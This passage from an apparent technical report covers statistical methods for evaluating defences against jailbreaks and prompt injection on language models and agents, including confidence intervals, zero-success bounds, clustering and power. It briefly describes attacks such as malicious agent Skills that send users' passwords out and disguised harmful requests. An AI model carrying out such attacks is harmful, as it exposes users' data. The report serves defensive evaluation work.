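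With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies between samples. If all the observed results are failures, every new sample is too, so the interval again has zero width.

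The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, many of which are near the middle of the range, where the CLT works best. Coverage is worse for a strong defence. With a true ASR of 2% and 100 trials, the standard interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of such experiments have no successes.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The standard interval calculates the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson's method instead considers every possible true rate, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For an observed rate r from n trials and z = 1.96, the limits are

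[ r + z²/(2n) ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson score interval always stays between 0 and 1, and it keeps a positive width after zero successes. With zero successes in n trials, its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. The interval runs from 0% to 28% for B's ten failed attacks, and from 17% to 69% for A's four successes in ten.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact alternative based on binomial probabilities. It guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but it is often wider than necessary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to a figure from the model card for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%, whereas the standard formula gives 0.03% to 2.4%.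 The Wilson interval is about 0.48% to 3.09%. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so all these intervals describe the rate per prompt.

For the same results, four successes in ten against A and none in ten against B, Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals into a 95% interval for the gap between the defences, about 4 to 69 percentage points. B is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues describe Newcombe's method as better than the CLT but harder to implement, and recommend a Bayesian comparison for small samples.

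A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. In the example, this gives a 1.8% probability that B is really the worse defence. They also report a connection that P. M. Altham found in 1969 between this calculation and Fisher's test. Half of Fisher's two-sided p-value, 4.3%, is the probability that B is worse under an extreme prior that puts A's ASR near 0% and B's near 100%. This prior favours the defence that went on to do worse, which is another way to see why Fisher's test is so cautious.

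A uniform prior is a poor fit for strong defences because it gives as much weight to an ASR above 50% as to one below it. Bowyer and colleagues simulated cases in which the true rates clustered in a narrower range than the prior assumed. Their Bayesian intervals were too wide in these cases, though the problem shrank quickly with more data. For someone deciding whether to rely on a defence, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

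### What zero successes rule out

After zero successes in n independent attacks, the most useful figure is an upper bound on the true ASR. If the true rate is p, the probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the probability of seeing no successes would be below 5%. Unless n is small, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

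| Independent attacks, none successful | Approximation 3/n | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper limit of two-sided Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The Wilson limit is usually higher than the one-sided bound because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. For *SecureGARD*'s ASR of 0.0 ± 0.0 over 1,908 attacked executions, the one-sided bound would be about 0.16% if the executions were independent. This is a strong result, and the bound describes it better than "± 0.0".

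The bound can also show that a result is weaker than it sounds. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an ASR of 0%. The evaluation used 55 distinct attacks, two language models and 400 attack instances. If all 400 were independent trials against the defence, the 95% bound on its ASR would be about 0.7%.

However, only 200 of the 400 runs had a defence switched on. The other 200 tested the undefended systems, and 55 of those attacks succeeded. Of the defended runs, 100 used a simple rule-based filter. Another 50 used a coordinator, which classifies the user's input before it reaches the main model. The last 50 used a chain, in which a second model checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. Only the coordinator and the chain are multi-agent defences.

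| Which trials count | Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 runs, as if all were defended | 400 | 0.7% |
| All defended runs | 200 | 1.5% |
| The two multi-agent defences together | 100 | 3.0% |
| Either multi-agent defence alone | 50 | 5.8% |
| The distinct attacks, once each | 55 | 5.3% |
| The distinct attacks in either multi-agent test suite | 15 | 18.1% |

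The last two rows matter because repeating an attack may add little new information, so 400 trials may not be 400 independent units. The test suites for the coordinator and the chain contained only 15 attacks each. If each attack always gave the same outcome, the 50 runs would provide no more information than 15.

The results are still good evidence that the multi-agent defences help. Without protection, 10 of 50 attacks succeeded in the coordinator's tests and 15 of 50 in the chain's. With each defence in place, 0 of 50 succeeded. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.001 and 0.00002 for these differences, again treating the runs as independent. The evidence for complete protection is much weaker, since a defence with a true ASR of 3% would stop 50 independent attacks in a row about 22% of the time.

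The results also don't show how the three defences rank. Attacks succeeded in 0 of 100, 0 of 50 and 0 of 50 trials, but the true success rates could still differ by several percentage points. Welch's test would be undefined for every pair, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of 1, which would not show that the defences are equal. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all three gave identical protection, and they attribute this success more to thorough detection than to sophisticated design. The paper also lists zero variance as a strength of all three, although any defence has zero variance when every recorded attack fails.

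### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

A clean result makes rates above the upper bound implausible. Kaur considers how strongly that result favours one particular rate over another. The analysis concerns harmful outputs from a single model, but the same mathematics applies to successful attacks on a defended system.

The calculation compares two hypotheses, a high attack success rate and half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the ratio in favour of the lower rate is [(1 − low rate)/(1 − high rate)]ⁿ. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. The table converts some of the paper's figures from bits to ratios.

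| Rates compared | No harmful output in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

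Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is good evidence only that they aren't fairly common. If the true rate were 1%, we would expect about five, so finding none would be surprising. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce none 59% of the time. At 0.01%, we would expect none, just as we would if the rate were zero, so the result barely helps us tell those two cases apart.

Kaur also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger above that. Once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%, even one harmful output favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more. In the first two rows of the table, both results therefore count in the model's favour, but the clean one counts for more.

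When failures are very rare, the testing budget limits what a comparison can show. Kaur asks when a run with no failures can at least double the odds in favour of the lower rate. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, this is impossible if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. More prompts of the same kind won't help within that budget. A more sensitive judge might, because counting borderline responses as harmful raises the rate and reduces the number of trials needed, but the result then covers a broader kind of failure.

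A better attack can help too. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-team campaign, in which testers adapt their attacks as they go, that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, one failed campaign gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is safe. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against a safe model, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. An attack with a high ASR is therefore useful for telling good defences from bad ones only if it also fails against good defences.

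Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, and the zero-event bound behind it dates from 1983. The results depend on trials being independent, and they use assumed failure rates because published estimates for leading models are scarce. Kaur also distinguishes bounding one model's failure rate from comparing two models, which is harder. In the paper's simulations, a test with 520 prompts per model had only 22.6% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A benchmark large enough to show that a defence's ASR is probably below 1% can therefore be too small to show which of two such defences is better.

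### When Welch's test is acceptable for binary outcomes

Welch's test works well on zeros and ones when the samples are large and both rates are well away from 0 and 1. Suppose 300 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed against A and 250 of 1,000 against B. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.012, and Fisher's exact test gives about 0.014. Each measured success rate combines hundreds of successes and hundreds of failures, so it is close to normally distributed and its estimated variance is reliable.

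Running many trials does not make Welch's test reliable if successes remain rare. With 5 successes in 1,000 trials against defence A and none in 1,000 against defence B, Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.025 and Fisher's exact test gives 0.062. These are almost the same p-values as for 5 of 100 against 0 of 100, because most of the information about the gap comes from the five successes. A researcher should check the numbers of successes and failures for each defence as well as the number of trials. A count below 10 is a good reason to use an exact test and a Wilson or exact interval.

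Equal numbers of trials make Welch's test safer. With 1,000 trials per defence and a true ASR of 0.3% for both, its false-positive rate is just under 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals for the gap based on the t-distribution had better coverage than those based on the normal curve. In very small samples, however, the t-based intervals could be more than 100 percentage points wide, which made them useless.

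Bowyer and colleagues accept that CLT-based methods are adequate when their assumptions hold, as they often do with thousands of test cases. They give no sample size above which the methods are safe, because the threshold depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, perform no worse in large samples and do much better in small ones. This argument is especially strong for defence evaluations, because a successful defence pushes the ASR towards zero, where the CLT approximation is least reliable.

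## What counts as an independent trial?

The exact tests and intervals for rare successes all depend on the number of trials and assume that the trials are independent. Trials are independent if, once we know a defence's true ASR, knowing the outcome of one trial doesn't help us predict the outcome of another. Defence evaluations often break this assumption. If a jailbreak prompt has worked four times out of four, a fifth attempt with it will probably work too, even if most other prompts fail.

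Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, because a filter that recognises the template may stop every version of it. Tests of one trained copy of a defence also tend to have similar results, because they all depend on what that copy happened to learn. In both cases the trials form clusters, and trials within a cluster are more alike than trials from different clusters.

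The independent unit is the smallest thing the researchers sampled separately, such as a prompt, a template or a training run. Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting every trial as a new observation when the independent unit is something larger. The inflated count makes the standard error too small, and usually the p-value too.

### How much information does a repeat add?

The answer depends on the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

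r = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

When each cluster consists of repeated samples from one prompt, r is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials that use the same prompt. If every prompt has the same chance of success, r is 0 and a repeat is as informative as a new prompt. At the other extreme, r is 1 when each prompt either always works or never works, so repeats add no information.

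Let v be the variance of a single trial. The sum of m independent trials has variance mv. If the trials are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rv, so the variance of the sum becomes

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance calculated as if the trials were independent. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information.

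With 50 prompts, 20 samples per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 trials give about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the observed ASR is 30%, the formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but the correct figure is 4.7. The 95% interval widens from 27–33% to 21–39%.

Suppose researchers test two equally good defences, each on its own set of 50 such prompts, and treat all the trials as independent. They would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level about 55% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

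The next table divides 1,000 trials in different ways, with r fixed at 0.5.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 |

Taking more samples per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. With k clusters, the trials never provide more information than k/r independent trials would, however many samples are taken. For 50 prompts and r = 0.5 the limit is 100 independent trials, so raising the number of samples per prompt from 20 to 1,000 would add 49,000 trials but only as much information as about five independent ones.

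Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. Suppose researchers train a defence three times and attack each copy 1,000 times, and the correlation between attacks on the same copy is 0.05. The design effect is about 51, so the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 59 independent ones.

### Clustered standard errors

Social scientists developed a standard error that takes clusters into account without requiring a separate estimate of r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and allows for the possibility that they arrive in related groups. For n scores with average s̄, the formula is

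clustered standard error = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores from the same cluster. If two scores in a cluster lie on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations from it is positive and raises the result. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

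Defence A in the first table of this report faced ten prompts under five seeds, and 20 of the 50 attacks succeeded, an observed ASR of 40%. The standard error of that ASR depends on what counts as an independent trial. Treating all 50 outcomes as independent gives 7.0 percentage points. Calculating it from the success rates of the five runs, one per seed, gives 3.2 points, which describes how much the ASR would vary with new seeds. Grouping the outcomes by prompt gives 12.7 points, which describes how much it would vary with new prompts.

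Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three existing tests. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems each translated into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. The correction can therefore be large or small, and researchers can't tell which without calculating it.

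Repeated sampling still has some value. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages, not from the pooled answers. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to r = 1/3. Compared with one sample per question, two samples reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds.

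Lowering the model's temperature is not a good substitute for repeated sampling. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always succeeds on questions where its probability of success was above one half and always fails on the rest. The variation between repeats disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller advises changing the temperature only if researchers want to study the model at the new setting.

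Clustered standard errors also need enough clusters, because they rely on the central limit theorem applied to clusters instead of trials. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples therefore applies to an evaluation with thousands of trials but only ten templates.

### How large is the correlation in practice?

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured r for AI agents on two sets of questions: GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. They gave most agents each question 64 times. Values of r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. These experiments tested ability, not resistance to attacks, but they suggest 0.5 is a reasonable value for planning until someone measures r for the attack in question.

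On the hardest level of GAIA, which has 26 questions, GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% of attempts correctly, with r = 0.629. The 1,664 attempts are therefore worth about 41 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of attempts, which would be 1.2 points here. The design effect raises it to 7.8. Their recommendation conflicts with a later formula in the same paper, which correctly separates the variance between questions from the variance within them:

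variance of the average = between-question variance / n + within-question variance / (nT)

In this formula, n is the number of questions and T is the number of attempts at each. With a fixed budget of attempts, nT is constant, so only more questions can reduce the variance. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 questions with 4 attempts each to 10 questions with 40 attempts each. They assume that the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance, and find that the larger set of questions gives a 68% lower standard error. Their ratio implies an r of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but with r = 0.30 the standard error would still be 61% lower.

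Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high r as a good sign because consistent agents give more predictable results. They add that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if r also rises. That rule would not work for defences. A defence that reduced every prompt to the same 1% success rate would have an r of zero, even though it would be better than one that left a few prompts working every time.

Templates can produce an even higher correlation than repeated questions do. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small Qwen maths model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying only how many templates they came from.

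| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true variation more than tripled across the rows. With ten templates, it contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a form of the bootstrap, worked much better, but ten templates were too few for its coverage to reach 95%.

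Qiu also asked whether researchers can predict the loss of precision before they run an evaluation. A pilot on 15 of the original questions gave r = 0.74. From this, the design effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77 if the problems came from ten templates instead of 100. On the remaining questions, the factor was 3.52. The formula underestimated the increase because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas samples of 100 from a small pool differ little from one another. A calculation that accounted for the size of the pool predicted 3.49.

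The correlation was far lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where r was about 0.04. But 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Intervals from resampling repositories covered the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository contains no evidence about how repositories differ. Qiu instead takes r from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples from both benchmarks.

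The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, where coverage was still only 76% with ten templates. Many jailbreak papers report the same kind of quantity, the share of requests on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. A defence evaluation with 100 prompts from ten jailbreak templates has a similar structure to the last row of Qiu's table. Its correlation could be closer to 0.74 or to 0.04, depending on how much the template determines the outcome.

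### The same defence at 0.03 and 0.06

Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RUNTIMETICKETS*, report significance tests using two different units of analysis. They study Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a task. A malicious Skill might help write a report but also send the user's passwords to an outsider. The RuntimeTickets defence checks the recipient, content and number of outgoing messages against what the task requires. They compare it with an allow-list, which lets through any message to an approved address, up to a fixed limit.

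One study built pairs of Skills, one malicious and one harmless, and ran the same pairs on four combinations of agent software and language model. Malicious messages got through in 15.8% of attack runs under the allow-list and in none under RuntimeTickets. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03 for this difference, but one malicious Skill could contribute up to four runs per defence, so the runs were not independent samples of malicious Skills.

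Gao and colleagues therefore also counted each pair once. An unauthorised message reached a recipient in 45.5% of pairs under the allow-list and in none under RuntimeTickets, and an exact sign test gives p = 0.06. The sign test uses only the pairs on which the defences differ, and the reported figures are consistent with five such pairs out of 11. If the defences were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all five would favour the same one would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625.

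No result on five pairs could have been significant at the 0.05 level. Significance requires at least six pairs, and if there are only six, all must differ in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.031. *Breaking the Assumptions* derives the same minimum for defences that certify an answer by a unanimous vote over several copies.

The change of unit only partly explains the change from 0.03 to 0.06. The test over runs includes only runs that ended normally and counts messages that match the planted attack, while the test over pairs includes every attempted execution and counts any unauthorised message. Gao and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two scales directly. They had specified the analysis by pairs before seeing any results, which makes it more credible.

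RuntimeTickets only adds restrictions to the allow-list, so for the same sequence of requests it can't forward a message that the allow-list would block. This design leaves little doubt about which defence is stricter, and neither p-value reflects that evidence. The estimate of how often the extra strictness would stop an attack by a new malicious Skill is much less certain, because it comes from about 11 pairs.

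### Trial-level and case-level success rates

Researchers can remove the dependence between repeated trials by reducing them to one result per prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, an evaluation procedure turns several answers to each of 50 harmful requests into a single success or failure. This makes the request the unit, but it also changes the ASR from the share of answers that succeeded to the share of requests that did.

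*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a trial-level and a case-level attack success rate (ASR). The paper studies servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Its defence, SpellSmith, adds security guidance to each tool's description and makes the model reconsider each call before carrying it out. The trial-level ASR is the share of all attack trials that succeed. The case-level ASR is the share of the 792 test cases, each a malicious prompt, on which at least one trial succeeds.

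| Setting | Trial-level ASR | Case-level ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.61% | 63.89% |
| Reconsidering calls only | 2.19% | 3.16% |
| Full SpellSmith defence | 0.04% | 0.13% |

The last row is consistent with a single success in 2,376 trials, at three trials per prompt. If the three trials on a prompt were independent, each with a 56.61% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 92% of prompts. The actual figure without a defence was 63.89%, so most prompts must have succeeded every time or failed every time. Together, the 56.61% and 63.89% figures imply that r is between about 0.70 and 0.85. The 2,376 trials therefore provide as much information as roughly 900 to 1,000 independent trials, which is not many more than the number of prompts.

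Both rates are valid. The trial-level rate describes an attacker who gets one attempt, and the case-level rate describes one who gets three. Only the case-level rate tends to rise with the number of attempts. To compare two attacks fairly, one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore limits each to five candidate responses per request.

Counting cases instead of trials doesn't guarantee independence either. Shi and colleagues built their 792 prompts from 53 known vulnerabilities, or about 15 prompts per vulnerability, partly by rewording attacks with ten jailbreak strategies. If results for prompts that exploit the same vulnerability had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 2.4, and the 792 cases would provide about as much information as 330 independent ones.

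### Ignoring a pairing that exists

Pseudoreplication usually exaggerates the evidence. Researchers can also understate it by testing two defences on the same prompts and then analysing the results as if each defence had been tested on different prompts.

Suppose defences A and B each face the same 100 prompts once.

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds against A** | 20 | 15 |
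| **Attack fails against A** | 5 | 60 |

The ASR is 35% (35 of 100) for A and 25% (25 of 100) for B. An unpaired chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.12, but it allows for the possibility that A happened to receive harder prompts, which is impossible because both defences received the same ones.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the prompts that beat one defence but not the other. The 20 prompts that beat both and the 60 that beat neither give no evidence about which defence is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 20 prompts would be equally likely to beat only A or only B, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would be 0.041.

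For larger counts there is an approximate version. If b prompts beat only A and c beat only B, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and researchers compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the example it equals 4.05, which gives p = 0.044. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing test results, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 differing outcomes and the approximation otherwise.

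The paired t-test applies the same idea to scores of any kind. It subtracts B's score from A's for each prompt and then tests whether the average difference is zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of prompts. In the example there are fifteen differences of 1, five of −1 and eighty of 0. Their average is 0.10 and its standard error 0.044, so t = 2.28 and p = 0.025. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. The unpaired interval runs from about −3 to 23 points.

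The paired interval is narrower because the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The two columns of outcomes in the example have a correlation of about 0.54, which removes more than half of the variance. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra trials. In one example with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.

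Pairing has no benefit if the matched results are not alike. In the table of ten prompts and five seeds, each run against A has a partner against B with the same seed. A paired t-test on the five per-seed differences gives p = 0.047, compared with 0.008 from Welch's test. The two defences' rates did not rise and fall together across seeds, so pairing by seed gained nothing and left only 4 degrees of freedom. Using the same seed doesn't ensure that two systems make the same random choices, because those choices diverge as soon as one defence changes the text that the model reads.

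Researchers sometimes have to create the pairing deliberately. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, disguise harmful requests with a language model that produces a different disguise each time, so they disguise each request once and reuse the result in every variant of the same experiment. In one comparison, they sent the same 100 undisguised requests as text and as images. A text-only guard blocked all of the text versions and none of the image versions, so the two conditions differed on every pair.

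Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and had to use unpaired tests because only the averages were public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though a paired analysis might have found some of them significant.

The two mistakes can partly cancel. Treating 20 samples from each of 50 prompts as independent gave a false positive rate of 55% when the defences faced separate sets of prompts. If two identical defences faced the same 50 prompts, the same test would give a rate of only about 0.6%, because prompt difficulty would affect both equally. Real defences have different weaknesses, so their rate could fall anywhere in between. An analysis that pairs the results by prompt doesn't rely on the mistakes cancelling.

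### The claim decides the unit

When a claim covers untested trials, the independent unit is whatever would be new in those trials. Three claims are possible for the ten-prompt table, and each needs a different analysis.

| B would still do better with | Independent unit | Units tested per defence | Suitable test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds and the same ten prompts | Run | 5 | Welch's t-test on run rates | 0.008 |
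| New prompts of the same kind | Prompt | 10 | Paired t-test on prompt rates | 0.032 |
| Newly trained copies of both defences | Trained copy | 1 | None possible | None |

For the second claim, we average the five outcomes for each prompt under each defence, then take the difference between the defences for each prompt. The ten differences average 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 38. Ignoring the pairing would raise the p-value to 0.23. The earlier McNemar test on this table gave a p-value of 0.006, but it treated all 50 combinations of prompt and seed as independent, even though one prompt, P7, supplied three of the eleven that favoured B. That p-value is therefore too low for a claim about new prompts.

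Ten prompts is also a small sample for a t-test. The permutation test in *evalci* does not assume normality. Instead, it reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For these ten differences, it gives p = 0.0625. The evidence that B would do better on new prompts is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence for new seeds (p = 0.008).

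Even the analysis by prompt assumes that the ten prompts represent those the claim covers. If all ten came from two templates, a claim about new templates would rest on two units. A claim about newly trained copies needs several training runs of each defence, because copies can differ as widely as the three RepNoise models did. A claim about both new prompts and new training runs needs several of each, and a multilevel model can then estimate the variation from each source separately.

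## What do small and unequal numbers of runs do to the result?

Each training run of a defence can take hours or days, so researchers often stop at three to six. A t-test still produces a p-value from so few runs, but its estimate of how much the runs vary is based on very little data.

### What three to six runs can show

Assume that run rates are normally distributed. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With ten runs, it extends from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. A mean ASR of 0.30 with an observed standard deviation of 0.05 over three runs is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.03 to 0.31.

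With few runs, the t-test requires a larger t, so it misses many real differences. To measure how many, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated 10,000 pairs of samples for each sample size and counted how often each test found the true difference. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its results vary greatly from seed to seed. The last two columns of the table below give their results for Welch's test on normal data. The "smallest significant gap" assumes that both defences have the same observed standard deviation (SD).

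| Runs per defence | t needed for p < 0.05 | Smallest significant gap | Power, true gap of 0.5 SD | Power, true gap of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.3 SD | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.5 SD | 9% | 27% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.9 SD | 19% | 55% |
| 20 | 2.02 | 0.6 SD | 34% | 86% |

With three runs and a true gap of half a standard deviation, the power of Welch's test, or its chance of detecting the gap, is about the same as the false positive rate set by its significance level. For a true gap of two standard deviations, its power is 37% with three runs, 77% with five and 99% with ten.

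Three runs can still be enough if the defence has a large effect. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs and the defence cuts it from 60% to 5%, the difference is 11 standard deviations and almost any test will detect it. Small numbers of runs are a problem mainly when researchers compare two reasonably good defences.

### How many runs are enough?

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the observed gap has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors. Chance puts the observed gap no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one in 80% of experiments, so the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. With n runs per defence and the same standard deviation for both, the standard error of the gap is SD × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

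n = 2 × 2.8² × (SD / gap)², or about 16 × (SD / gap)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, applies this formula to its own runs, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per configuration, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Because the formula uses the normal curve, it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small. A t-test needs 17 runs where the formula gives 16.

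The standard deviation in the formula usually comes from a pilot, and a small pilot tends to underestimate it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example with a true standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.9. A researcher who knew the true value would plan 17 runs, but one whose five-run pilot gave 0.6, which is not unusual, would plan only 7. The paper recommends at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula suggests. A 20-run pilot is impractical for most researchers who retrain a defence for every run. A precaution that doesn't require a larger pilot is to repeat the calculation with a standard deviation near the top of its confidence interval.

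The number of runs needed also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The same paper compares two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With five seeds per version, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The paper calculates that ten seeds per version would raise the power to about 80% in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 seeds per version for the same power.

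### How many prompts are enough?

If each independent attack trial gives a success or a failure, the success rates determine the variance, so no pilot is needed to estimate it. For two true ASRs p and q with average m, the number of independent trials per defence for 80% power is

n = [ 1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ]² / (p − q)²

The first square root describes the variation if both defences had the same ASR, which sets the threshold for significance. The second describes the variation under the rates we expect.

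The formula gives about 293 trials per defence to distinguish 30% from 20%. Fisher's exact test would need about 313 because it is more conservative. Distinguishing 30% from 10% takes about 62 trials per defence, while distinguishing 30% from 25% takes about 1,250.

Common safety datasets are small by this standard. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that these datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that published evaluations have used subsets of as few as 40. In their example, 75 successes in 150 trials gives a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They also reanalysed key results of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues and found that these would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

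| Independent trials per defence | Power for 30% against 20% | Average gap among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 22 points |
| 100 | 38% | 16 points |
| 200 | 64% | 12.5 points |
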